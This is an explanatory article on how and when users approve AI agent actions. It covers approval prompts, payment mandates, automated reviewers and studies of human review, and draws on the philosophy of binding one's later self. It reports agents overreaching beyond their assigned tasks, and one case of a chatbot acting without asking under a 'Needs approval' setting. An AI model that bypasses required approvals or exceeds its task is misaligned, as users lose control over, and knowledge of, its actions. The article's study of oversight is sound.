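# Timing of human approvals for AI agent actions

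## What an approval is and when it can be given

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks by taking actions through software tools, such as sending an email, running a command or paying for a hotel room. An agent saves its user the most work when nobody has to watch it, but its actions can put the user's money, files and reputation at risk, so most agents need the user's approval for at least some of what they do. An approval is the user's decision to allow an action or a class of actions. The user can give it before the agent starts, at the moment of each action, or afterwards, when the user can only accept the result or try to reverse it.

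The timing of an approval affects how good the decision is. A user who decides early has to guess at the circumstances, and one who decides late may find that the agent has already spent the money. The standard for judging these decisions is the user's considered wish, meaning what the user would choose when informed, unhurried and paying attention to the action. An approval can fail that standard by letting through overreach, which is an action that goes beyond the task the user assigned. It can also fail within the task, for example when the agent books a flight so early that nobody would want it.

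### Where software can hold an action

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) defines agents as systems that pair a large language model with non-AI components to call and execute external tools. The non-AI components are what matter for approval, because a language model by itself only produces text. To act, the model writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and fills in its inputs, such as the amount and payee for a payment tool. Another program then reads the request and carries it out. Under the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, each tool has a name and a schema of the inputs it accepts, and the model can find and call tools on its own.

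Software can pause an action after it is requested and before it runs. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide for developers, uses the example of a tool that cancels a customer's order. When the model calls the tool, the run records an interruption instead of cancelling the order, and returns the pending call with a saved state. The application approves or rejects the call, and the same run resumes from that state. The application can store the state, so the decision does not have to be immediate.

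None of this guarantees that a person decides. In OpenAI's sample program, a loop approves every pending call as soon as it appears, and it is up to the developer to add a step there that asks the user. The Model Context Protocol also only recommends that a person be able to deny calls and that users see a tool's inputs first. It uses the word "SHOULD", which in standards marks a recommendation.

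Products often place several checks in the gap. In Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, a call passes through up to six steps:

1. Hooks, which are scripts that a developer has written, can block the call.
2. A matching deny rule blocks it, even in the mode that skips most prompts.
3. A matching ask rule sends it out for confirmation.
4. The permission mode, a general setting for the session, may settle it.
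5. A matching allow rule approves it.
6. Whatever is left goes to the application, which can ask the user.

Because of this order, a call that an allow rule approves never reaches the sixth step, so any check the developer put there is silently skipped. Decisions made at different times can also apply to the same call, such as a rule from last month, a mode the user picked this morning, and a question on the screen now.

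It is less clear how much a single approval should cover. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues for a decision on every tool call instead of broad trust up front. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) observes that several calls may carry out one decision, so a new call needs no new approval if it stays within what the user already granted. For example, booking a flight might take a search, a seat reservation, a form with passport details and a payment, but few people would consider these four separate decisions. The two positions are compatible if software checks every call and the user decides only when a call falls outside an earlier grant.

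### A trip to Lisbon

Suppose Marta is going to a three-day conference in Lisbon. She asks her agent to book the travel and the hotel, answer the invitations that arrive for those days, and make the necessary payments. She will spend at most 900 euros in all, and she wants nothing about the trip posted publicly. The agent has tools for her calendar, her email, the web and her card. One invitation, to a dinner, has a reply button on an event page that anyone can read, so a "yes" would also be a public post.

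On 12 November 2026, Travelport, Booked AI, Basis Theory and Mastercard announced that an agent had found, booked, paid for and ticketed a flight in a live demonstration, according to FinWave Japan's *Travelportなど4社、AIエージェントが航空券の検索・予約・決済・発券を完了* (2026). The user approved the exact booking and price before payment. A Mastercard system tied that approval to the transaction, so that any payment that doesn't match it is stopped and any further purchase needs a new approval. The companies gave no date for a public launch.

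### The points of decision

Marta's agent could get its approvals at five points. The table sets them out in order of time.

| Point of decision | Who decides | What they can see | What they can still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing rule, before any particular task | Marta | A class of actions ("payments"), with no actual case | Everything |
| Plan approval or mandate, before the agent starts on the trip | Marta | The proposed steps and limits, with prices as estimates | The plan, the limits, the expiry date |
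| Approval prompt, just before an action | Marta | This flight at this fare, as far as the prompt shows it | This action and the later ones |
| Automated review, at the same moment | A model | The call and whatever context the software supplies | This action, by blocking it or passing it on |
| Review afterwards, with undo | Marta | What actually happened | Only what the tool or the other party lets her reverse |

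With a standing rule, a person decides in advance how to treat a whole class of actions: allow, ask or never. Marta might allow her agent to read the calendar, have it ask before payments, and forbid public posts. Only "allow" and "never" settle the matter in advance, since "ask" postpones the decision until the action comes up. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compares rules of this kind with prompts and automated review.

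Plan approval is a single decision on the agent's proposed course of action, made before the agent begins. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads files and explores but normally doesn't edit the user's source code until the user approves a written plan. According to Anthropic's documentation, the user can send the plan back with comments or rewrite it in a text editor. When approving the plan, the user also chooses whether to check each edit by hand or leave the checking to a model, which sets the timing of later decisions. For Marta, the agent might propose booking a morning flight and a hotel near the venue, and declining anything on the second evening.

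A plan approval binds only the agent's own software, while a mandate is a recorded authorization that others can check, with limits such as an amount, a seller and an expiry date. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a specification for purchases by agents, covers two situations. If the user is present, they see the final checkout and approve that exact purchase, so the mandate records an approval given at the moment of action. If the user will be absent, they approve constraints in advance. The agent later assembles a purchase that fits them, signs it with its own key and presents it along with the approved constraints. The seller checks the purchase against each constraint on the checkout, and the company that supplies the card credentials checks it against each constraint on the payment. If Marta authorizes a flight for up to 300 euros, these checks should reject a 340-euro fare even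 if her agent tries to pay it. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that still lets the agent finish the task. In a dispute, the mandates and receipts together serve as evidence of what the user and each party saw.

An approval prompt asks the user to allow or deny an action just before the agent takes it. By then the actual flight and fare are known. An automated reviewer can act at the same point, allowing or blocking each action in the user's place or passing it on. Claude Code's version, auto mode, uses a second model to block actions that exceed the user's request, reach unfamiliar systems or seem to follow from hostile text the agent has read. When it blocks an action, the agent tries another approach or asks the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that manual prompts return after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Such a reviewer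 could plausibly catch a payment to a stranger, but it can't detect that Marta hates early flights unless she has mentioned it somewhere the reviewer can read.

When Marta reviews actions afterwards, she has the best information about what the agent did but the least power to change it. This timing suits file edits. Claude Code, for example, has a mode in which the agent edits freely inside the working folder and the user inspects the changes later. For the trip, how well it works depends on the action. Marta can delete a calendar entry in a second, cancel a refundable room until its deadline, and withdraw from a dinner with some embarrassment. She can also take down a public post, but she can't make people forget what they have already read.

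### What researchers propose and what companies sell

Michael and Roesner surveyed 21 proposals from 2024 to 2026 for permissions that users control. In late May and early June 2026, they also tested five commercial agents: Anthropic's Claude chatbot and its desktop agent Claude Cowork, ChatGPT in its chat and agent modes, and OpenAI's coding agent Codex. If an agent let them grant permissions, they gave it some access, such as to a Gmail account opened for the test, and set it tasks under each available setting. They then withdrew the access and checked whether it had ended.

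Twelve of the 21 proposals save the user effort by reducing what they have to specify. Six accept rules in everyday language, five infer permissions from the request and its context, and one extrapolates from a few earlier choices. Only three of the 21 rely on the user to judge actions as they come up.

The products tended either to prompt the user often or to rely on automated review that the user could barely see. ChatGPT's chat mode required explicit approval for every action under a permission policy, and Michael and Roesner found no way to grant it in advance. In ChatGPT's agent mode, which works through a remote browser, they found no permissions to set, and the agent opened Gmail without asking. Codex had a clear switch for automated review, off by default, but it applied to every tool in the session or to none. The Claude chatbot let users set a tool to "Always allow", "Blocked" or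 "Needs approval", but under "Needs approval" it sometimes created an email draft without asking. Michael and Roesner attribute this to a model approving the action without telling the user. They reproduced the behaviour at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic.

These observations were made from outside two companies' closed products at one moment, and the products have since changed. On 14 August 2026 Anthropic began to make auto mode the default in Claude Code, and in October it announced the same for most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. This moves the common case from the first extreme towards the second. The Claude finding matters because it suggests that a setting's label may be a poor guide to who decides. If Marta had chosen "Needs approval" for her email, she would reasonably have believed that she was seeing everything.

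### Choices within a prompt

Approval prompts are still common. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined the public documentation of 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found that 15 prompt for approval at the moment of action. For decisions made in advance, 16 let people set boundaries on what the agent can reach, and 14 let them write policies. They also found that no product left safety decisions to a model alone, but auto mode has since made that finding out of date.

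They break the design of a prompt into six choices. Take the prompt before Marta's hotel payment:

- **What she approves.** It could be the single payment, a batch of related bookings, the whole plan, or wider access for the agent.
- **How far her answer reaches.** It may hold for this one call, for the payment tool in general, or for the rest of the session.
- **What triggers the prompt.** Some products ask about every action. Others ask only when an action crosses a fixed boundary, matches a list of dangerous patterns, looks risky, or falls under a rule she wrote.
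- **Which answers she can give.** "Allow" and "deny" are the minimum. She might also be able to make the answer permanent, change the amount before approving, or add a comment.
- **How the design limits interruptions.** It can remember earlier answers, for instance, or let anything inside a closed-off environment run unasked.
- **What the prompt shows.** This ranges from a bare "Allow this action?" through the raw text of the command to an explanation of the risk or a full preview of the result.

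In practice, these choices combine badly. Wang and colleagues found that most products ask for approval of single commands, and that these prompts show the least information, often one line of raw text. Richer displays, such as previews of changes and summaries of plans, accompany the rarer kinds of approval. The most common set of answers is allow or deny, plus an option to remember the choice. If Marta clicks "always allow" on the hotel payment, she sets a standing rule for payments while looking at only one hotel. In most of the products, such permissions could widen during a session but not narrow.

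### How consent loses its value

An approval can be genuine when the user gives it and still be a poor guide to what they want. One cause is habituation, in which people respond less to something that keeps recurring without consequence, such as a prompt that nearly always concerns something harmless. In an experiment by Anthropic, people blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after fifty or more prompts. After allowing thirty calendar entries and polite replies, Marta allows the thirty-first action, which is the "yes" on the public event page.

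The other cause is the passage of time. A stale approval is an advance approval still in force after the circumstances or wishes behind it have changed. Michael and Roesner found that only six of the 21 proposals clearly let users change or revoke a permission after setting it, and they criticize designs that apply a one-time decision to all later circumstances. Marta approves the trip on Monday, with a mandate that runs until Friday. On Wednesday the organizers move the conference online, but on Thursday her agent still pays for a non-refundable room within the limit, as she authorized.

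## Deciding what counts as the user's considered wish

When Marta's agent paid for the hotel room on Thursday, it kept to its task and her limit, yet she would call the payment a mistake. Anyone who says an approval scheme got something wrong needs a standard to judge it by. One candidate is the scope of the assigned task, which an outsider can check by reading Marta's request. Another is the preference she stated beforehand in a rule, limit or instruction. A third is the choice she makes when the approval prompt appears, and a fourth is her judgement later, when she has the facts and time to consider them.

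None of these four standards is quite her considered wish. Her later review comes closest, but by then the money has gone and she knows how things turned out. It is safer to treat all four as evidence of that wish, which nobody observes directly.

### How the standards come apart

Suppose the agent, while booking the flight, finds a 12-dollar insurance policy that refunds the fare if Marta falls ill. She never mentioned insurance, and the trip can go ahead without it, so buying it without asking would be overreach. If the agent asks for approval while she is busy, she may refuse because the policy looks like the extras airlines push at every checkout. When she reads the terms at the weekend, she may well wish she had accepted.

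The table sets this beside four other actions from the same trip.

| Action | Assigned task | Stated beforehand | Choice at the moment | Unhurried review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the 12-dollar insurance | Outside | Nothing | Denies it as a checkout extra | Would have welcomed it |
| Book the cheapest flight, at 6 a.m. | Inside | Nothing | Allows it, looking only at the fare | Regrets it |
| Accept the dinner on the public page | Inside | Forbidden | Allows it, after thirty harmless prompts | Regrets it |
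| Pay for the room after the conference moves online | Inside | Allowed, up to the limit | No prompt appears | Regrets it |
| Book the last direct flight, taking the total to 930 euros | Inside | Forbidden | Allows it, because the alternative is a night in Madrid | Is glad of it |

The four standards disagree in these cases, but they give the same answer for most of what the agent does, such as entering the flight in her calendar. Still, the choice of standard can change how one interprets an experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, participants mostly chose "ask" for their rules and then approved many actions outside their original requests. Those approvals were failures by the standard of task scope, though some may have been like the insurance.

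In several of these rows, what Marta wants at one time conflicts with what she wants at another. Economists and philosophers have long argued about whether the earlier or the later wish should prevail.

### Binding oneself in advance

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them, and he orders the men to ignore him if he begs for release. A decision that someone makes to bind their later self is called a Ulysses contract. In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) writes that he often asks his students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. An agent faces much the same problem when a user's click on Thursday contradicts a rule they set on Monday.

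The social theorist Jon Elster gives the standard account of why people make such contracts. In *Ulysses Revisited* (2000), he argues that they want protection against passion, changes in their preferences, and time-inconsistency, in which they abandon a plan merely because the time to act is closer. His *Explaining Social Behavior* illustrates time-inconsistency with a formula in which a reward of size *r* that is *t* periods away has a present value of *r*/(1 + *t*). Suppose a person can choose between a reward of 3 and a reward of 10 that arrives three periods later. Six periods before the smaller reward is due, it is worth 3/7, or about 0.43, and the larger is worth 10/10, or 1, so the person intends to wait. When the smaller reward becomes available, it is worth 3 and the larger only 10/4, or 2.5, so the person takes the smaller one despite having learned nothing new.

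Suppose Marta knows that she buys seat upgrades at the checkout and regrets them later. On Monday she tells the agent to refuse any upgrade, even if she asks for one. This looks like a weak Ulysses contract. On Elster's definition, as Verbeek (2007) restates it, a person commits herself when an act now leaves her with only some of the options she would otherwise have had later. Marta can still cancel her instruction or buy the upgrade herself on the airline's website, so the instruction mainly adds trouble and a pause, although Elster also lists cost and delay as commitment devices.

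Most instructions are not meant to bind the user's later choices. Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, describes two hotel guests who both expect to want a film in the evening. The first, as people normally do, makes sure the room has a television so that he can watch one. The second asks for a room without a television to stop himself from watching. When Marta writes "a hotel near the venue", she is predicting what she will want, as the first guest does. If she later prefers a hotel by the river, there is no earlier wish to protect from the new one. The ban on upgrades is closer to a vow, and the argument for overriding her later choice applies only to instructions of this kind.

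Even for vows, the argument has gaps. People can bind themselves while emotional, although the traditional claim, which Elster (2003) discusses in *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it*, is that they do so calmly to forestall later emotional decisions. According to Elster, many Belgians after the Second World War wanted collaborators tried quickly, while they were still angry, because they remembered how the will to punish collaborators had faded after the First. Marta could likewise quarrel with a colleague and, an hour later, tell her agent to decline everything from him. Schelling lists this danger among his objections to legally enforceable vows, along with emergencies and honest changes of mind. People may also keep following a rule when it no longer serves its purpose. Elster imagines a man who walks five miles through a blizzard to buy a toothbrush because he has sworn never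 to miss a night of brushing.

It also matters who sets the constraint. In the preface to *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster qualifies his earlier view of constitutions as self-binding by noting that Ulysses also stopped his rowers' ears. Similarly, a software company's default or an employer's policy may be sensible, but it isn't evidence of what Marta decided when she was calmer.

### Dworkin, Dresser and the later self

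The dispute is sharpest over dementia. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discusses Margo, a woman with advanced dementia whom a medical student called "one of the happiest people I have known". Dworkin asks readers to imagine that Margo had earlier signed an advance directive, a written instruction about future care, refusing all but palliative treatment if she developed dementia (Bae 2018, *Interpreting and Improving Advanced Directives for Dementia Patients*). If she contracts pneumonia, antibiotics could extend a life she seems to enjoy. Withholding them may look cruel, but *Life's Dominion* defends the directive, and *Personhood, Critical Interests, and the Moral Imperative of Advance Directives* reports Dworkin's answer that ignoring it would be crueller.

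Dworkin's defence rests on a distinction between experiential and critical interests, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* explains. Experiential interests are interests in having good experiences, and they lapse when the experience is no longer possible. For example, satisfying a woman's childhood wish to play with dolls does her no good as an adult. Critical interests are interests in having what one values come about, whether or not one experiences it. A sailor who cared about his wooden boat has a critical interest in its preservation, which his friends can serve after his death. For Dworkin, Margo's wish to avoid the indignity of dementia is likewise still hers, although she no longer understands it. Dworkin (1986) had already accepted in *Autonomy and the Demented Self* that viewing a person as she is now and viewing her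 whole life can lead to opposite conclusions about what is best for her.

The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser gives more weight to the patient as she is now. According to the encyclopedia's summary, she argued in 1986 that a decision can affect only the present and the future, so there is no use in catering to past interests. She also questions whether someone whose psychology has changed so drastically is still the individual who signed the directive. Dresser's *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) concludes that carers should sometimes disregard a directive to hasten death if the patient can still enjoy and take part in her life. Her *Advance Care Planning* gives three reasons for limiting such directives: people face barriers to an informed choice, they predict their quality of life with dementia badly, and the directive may harm the person they become. More generally, people often misjudge how they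 will feel later, as the American Bar Foundation's *Balancing Past vs Future Values in Decision-Making* (2020) points out.

But Marta is competent on both Monday and Thursday. Dworkin gives the earlier self authority only when the later self has lost the capacity for autonomy altogether, and difficulty with one complicated decision doesn't amount to that. If Marta changes her mind with full attention, his argument gives no reason to hold her to Monday's instruction. *Autonomy and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives* goes further, arguing that respect for autonomy requires honouring only the desires a person has now. Both sides of the dementia debate would therefore favour what Marta wants on Thursday.

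Their disagreement still helps in judging a careless click. Marta's ban on public posts probably expresses a lasting concern for privacy, which a post would damage whether or not she felt bad about it. Her dislike of early flights is about how a morning feels, so it no longer matters if she turns out not to mind them. The encyclopedia also describes an alternative to Dworkin's view by the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska. She observes that a patient may keep her values while being too confused to act on them, and thinks the surrogate, who decides on the patient's behalf, should then help her do so. A tired user at the thirty-first prompt is a much milder case. She still cares about privacy but doesn't notice that this click affects it.

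Medical law also has a standard close to the considered wish, called substituted judgement. A surrogate reconstructs what the patient would have wanted in the present circumstances if she were able to decide. Under the orthodox procedure, the surrogate is guided by the patient's advance directive, or by her past decisions and values if she left none. The surrogate turns to her best interests only when both are missing, and these usually mean what a reasonable person would want. An agent that can't reach Marta could decide about the insurance the same way, by looking for an instruction, then for similar purchases in the past, then at what most travellers would want for 12 dollars. But Marta can usually answer for herself, so the agent needs a reason to guess, such as a deadline or the burden of yet another interruption.

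### Preferences that form when someone asks

So far the argument has assumed that Marta has a wish about the insurance and that the difficulty is finding it. In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic reviews two decades of experiments that cast doubt on this assumption. People often form a preference while answering a question, and the form of the question affects which preference they form.

Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic ran an experiment in a Las Vegas casino. They offered gamblers two bets, in chips worth 25 cents each. One gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The other gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Each bet was worth 9 chips on average. The gamblers chose the two about equally often, but when they had to name a minimum selling price for each, they priced the long shot higher about 88% of the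 time. Among those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% asked more for the long shot. A person can't truly prefer each bet to the other, and the experiment gives no reason to trust the choice over the price.

The effect does not depend on money. In a study of road safety that Slovic describes, 67% of respondents chose the programme that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other respondents saw the same problem with one figure missing and filled in a figure that made the programmes equally attractive. Their figures implied that only 4% would have chosen the programme that saved more lives. Slovic favours the explanation that people who are choosing focus on the most important attribute, which gives them a good reason for their choice, while people who are matching weigh quantities. Marta could show the same effect. She might say yes when asked whether she wants her trip protected, but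 name four dollars when asked what protection is worth to her.

People may still have some settled wishes. Slovic applies the finding to choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, and economists eventually eliminated the reversals in experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Approval prompts provide repetition, but feedback is rarer, since Marta may never learn which of her clicks she would regret. Her ban on public posts may be firm, while she may have hardly any view on fare insurance until a prompt appears. In a later volume, also titled *The Construction of Preference*, Lichtenstein and Slovic add that people may use whatever cues are available, even misleading ones.

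If Marta gives the same answer under several fair ways of asking, that answer is her considered wish, and an approval scheme can get it right or wrong. If her answer depends on the wording even when she is calm and informed, she has more than one defensible answer, and neither should be scored as an error. Following the philosopher Douglas MacLean, Slovic points out that a doctor who frames the options helps build the patient's preference, and so can't claim to be only supplying facts. The same is true of whoever writes the approval prompt.

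### New information, pressure or inattention

When Marta's later choice contradicts an earlier instruction, one test is to imagine telling her on Monday what she knows on Thursday. If she would have changed the instruction, the later choice reflects new information. She would have changed it on learning that the conference had moved online, or that staying under 900 euros meant a night in Madrid. Schelling gives similar cases for a vow against smoking, in which the smoker learns that he is terminally ill or someone develops a harmless tobacco. But if Marta would have answered that this was exactly why she made the rule, as she would have with the seat upgrade, the later choice reflects pressure that she foresaw.

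Inattention is easier to deal with than pressure. Schelling describes the person who refuses to get out of bed as "not a different he, just an incomplete one". At the thirty-first prompt, Marta has no competing desire to publicize her dinner, so enforcing her ban doesn't mean siding with one self against another. Blocking the seat upgrade does mean taking sides, because she really wants it at the checkout.

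The test fails when someone can learn a fact only by living through it. Schelling opens his lecture with a film of *Moby Dick* in which sailors hold Captain Ahab down while a blacksmith cauterizes the stump of his leg, though he begs them not to. Schelling at first thought this an easy case, since he himself would thank the sailors afterwards. Then he doubted that his thanks would prove anything, because he was judging without facing the hot iron. Marta might ban taxis from her desk at home and discover at midnight, in the rain, with a suitcase, how hard the ban is on her. Her tiredness puts pressure on her, but she also underestimated it when she made the rule.

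A delay can sometimes show which wish is the considered one. Elster describes a cocaine clinic in Denver where doctors could leave a letter to the licensing board confessing their drug use, which the clinic would mail if they tested positive. A doctor could get the letter back by giving two weeks' notice. Many gave notice, but all of them withdrew it before the two weeks were up. These doctors were in treatment with their licences at stake, so the result may not apply to decisions like seat upgrades. Waiting may also be impractical when a fare can disappear in an hour. Still, the result suggests that asking again later can separate a passing wish from a settled one without anyone having to decide which self is genuine. Schelling notes that legal systems use delay in a similar way, for example by requiring two readings of a bill.

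### Which standard for which action

These arguments support a working rule in four parts:

1. For an action inside the task that is cheap to reverse, and on which the user has said nothing more specific, the scope of the task is enough. The calendar entry falls here.
2. If the user has stated a preference, it governs until she knowingly changes it or the facts behind it change. For a forecast, such as the hotel near the venue, an attentive change of mind is sufficient. For a vow, such as the ban on upgrades, she should also be able to point to a new fact or still want the change after a delay.
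3. If an action is costly or hard to reverse and the deciding facts appear only at the last minute, the choice at the moment governs, provided that she has those facts in view. A click on a fare with the departure time hidden doesn't count.
4. For an action outside the task on which she has said nothing, unhurried review is the right measure. The agent can't know that verdict in advance, so it should ask her or leave the action alone.

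Under this rule the public reply remains forbidden, because nothing suggests that Marta was thinking of her ban when she clicked. The permission to pay for the room lapses when the conference moves online. The 930-euro booking is right, since she knew she was exceeding her limit and had a new reason to. If the ticket for the 6 a.m. flight is non-refundable, the agent should show her the time clearly and let her decide. The agent should also ask about the insurance, and if her answer changes with the wording, either answer is acceptable.

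The rule is weakest where it depends on things software can't easily observe. People seldom say whether an instruction is a forecast or a vow, and the same words can express either. The software can ask the user for a new fact, but a user who wants the upgrade will find one. It is also hard to verify that the user paid attention, because careful and careless approvals leave the same record.

Unhurried review also has faults. If Marta stays healthy, the 12 dollars will look wasted, even though the purchase was sensible when she made it. A reviewer should therefore judge an action on what was knowable at the time, which is hard to do once the outcome is known. Marta also reviews the purchase in comfort, as Schelling did when he judged Ahab, and may be too hard on her earlier self, who was out in the rain. The wording of the review can shape her answer, as the wording of the prompt did.

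It also matters who applies the rule. Schelling admits that the people who help someone keep a resolution have their own stakes in how that person behaves. A company that earns a commission on insurance has a reason to count a hurried "yes" as the customer's real wish, while a company that fears complaints about its agent has a reason to count anything outside the task as an error.

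## How well people judge prompts as they arrive

A user's choice at a prompt is good evidence of what she would want on reflection only if she has looked at the action and understood it. Several studies from 2026 test how often people do this. Most of them involve programmers, who were the first to use agents on a large scale, but other users have trouble too. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, participants with no software background had themselves approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that ran under their own rules.

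### One dangerous command per session

In August 2026, Anthropic published the largest controlled experiment among these studies. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the text on the screen had changed.

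Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. Auto mode, the automated reviewer in Claude Code, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused 6 that auto mode allowed. Testers and auto mode both rejected 137 commands.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
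|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers refused about 5% of the commands that auto mode allowed and 15% of those it blocked, so the commands that got past the model seem to have been harder for people too. Asking both the model and a person would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the model alone.

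The testers did worse as sessions went on, refusing about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline fits habituation but accounts for only a small part of the failures. If the testers had kept to the early rate, they would have refused about 179 commands instead of 143 and still approved more than 870.

The decline itself is also open to doubt. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so nobody observed the same person getting worse. Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomized the position of the swapped prompt, or how many testers were in the early and late groups. If every tester saw the command after forty minutes, for example, people who click quickly would have answered more prompts by then. They would fill the late group, which could then do worse even if nobody's attention had changed. If Anthropic gave each tester a random position,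 the comparison is much stronger. The late commands probably weren't harder to recognize, since auto mode's block rate stayed flat regardless of session length.

The 13.6% is hard to apply to ordinary work. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had no files to lose. Some may have assumed, correctly, that a destructive command in a test environment would hurt nobody. Marta has more reason to read a prompt about a payment from her own card. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual, and a clearly dangerous command should be easier to spot than subtler overreach. The published data don't show which of these effects is larger. But low stakes can make people careless and probably don't affect a model in the same way, so the setting may have made auto mode look better by comparison. The testers' experience is also uncertain, because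 Anthropic describes them as "paid developers" in its chart and as professional testers in its text.

Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it published in the announcement that made auto mode the default. It did not list the dangerous commands, so outsiders can't check how clear the danger was. It also did not report how many harmless commands auto mode blocked in the same sessions, which matters because a reviewer that blocked everything would catch 100% of the dangerous commands.

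Anthropic's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports tests of the reviewer on other data. It blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by employees, so indiscriminate blocking probably doesn't explain the 89%. It also missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone too far. That sample is small, but real cases may be harder than the ones in the experiment. Anthropic also conceded there that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully. The experiment compared the model with the average tester, and few of the testers can have been that careful.

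Anthropic took the result as support for handing most of these decisions to a model, but even a perfectly fair comparison would not settle whether that is the right response. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the way developers build agents hinders good oversight, and that supporting the people who supervise agents should be a top priority. Anthropic's experiment does not rule out this view, because it compared people with a model and did not compare different kinds of prompts.

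### What a 97% approval rate can show

In ordinary use, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in the earlier article. Anthropic sees this as a sign that many users approve reflexively, though it accepts that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. If so, careful users would also have a high approval rate.

Suppose that a user sees 1,000 prompts and that 10 of them would do harm. The table compares three users who behave very differently.

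| User | Harmful actions refused, of 10 | Harmless actions refused, of 990 | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads every prompt, and sometimes prefers another approach | 10 | 20 | 97% |
| Refuses harmful actions as often as Anthropic's testers did | About 1 | About 29 | 97% |
| Refuses 3% of prompts at random | About 0.3 | About 29.7 | 97% |

If a user ought to refuse a share *p* of all prompts and actually refuses 3%, she caught at most 0.03/*p* of the bad ones. If *p* is 10%, she caught at most 30% of them, so the approval rate alone shows that she missed at least 70%. If *p* is 3% or less, the approval rate sets no such limit, and she could have caught all of them or none.

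Anthropic has not published *p* for Claude Code's prompts. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives the nearest figure. Claude classified nearly a million tool calls made through the company's public programming interface and judged 0.8% of them irreversible, such as an email to a customer. This figure is a rough guide at best, because many irreversible actions are what the user wants and some reversible ones are not. Claude Code also asks by default only before it runs commands or modifies files, so its prompts probably include a larger share of risky actions than tool calls in general. Still, a share below 3% is plausible, and in that case the approval rate can't show whether users are reviewing prompts carefully.

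The approval rate also depends on which prompts users still see. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and 62% had either used the mode that bypasses prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. These choices mostly remove prompts that people would have approved anyway, so the remaining prompts should be more doubtful. A 97% approval rate for those prompts is somewhat more worrying than the same rate for all actions, but knowing how much more would still require *p*. Users do reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, so they are willing to say no, although a plan may give them more to object to.

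The experiment avoids the problem by planting a command that everyone can agree is harmful. Its results, combined with the production figure, give a rough idea of how well people tell dangerous prompts from ordinary ones. Anthropic did not publish how often the testers refused ordinary prompts, but if they did so about 3% of the time, as users do, then early in a session they were nearly six times as likely to refuse a dangerous command as an ordinary one. After 50 prompts, they were less than twice as likely. This would mean the testers began with a modest ability to tell the two apart and lost most of it during the session.

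### Reviewers who expect trouble

People seem to do much better when they know that harmful requests are coming. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed more than 40,000 plays and 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. The game warned players about threats, which made up about 34% of the commands, and the average player missed one in three, while Anthropic's testers missed 86%. In an experiment by Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), reported in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, the participants' whole task was to review requests, half of which were unsafe. Those with a conventional prompt approved 55% of the unsafe requests, which falls between the other two results, and 91.7% of the benign ones.

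These studies differ in their participants, commands and stakes, so they can't show that expecting a problem caused the difference in results. They do suggest that results from a game or a security exercise will overstate how well people judge prompts in daily use. When Marta's agent asks about the thirty-first calendar entry, she has no particular reason to think that something is wrong.

Suspicious players in the game also blocked safe commands. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than one safe command in five. Players blocked `rm -rf dist/` 45% of the time, although it only deletes files that the next build recreates. Refusing a command that the user would approve on reflection is also an error, and an agent can't finish its work if its user does this often.

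### Repeat reviewers of agent-written code

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for changes over months rather than within a single session. They used reviews of pull requests, which are proposed changes to a software project, on GitHub. A reviewer can approve a pull request, ask for changes or only leave comments. This decision is slower than answering a prompt, and the reviewer has the whole change to read, but in both cases a person approves an agent's work before it takes effect. The study covers 400 people who each reviewed at least ten pull requests by agents. Together they wrote 11,429 reviews over about seven months in 2025.

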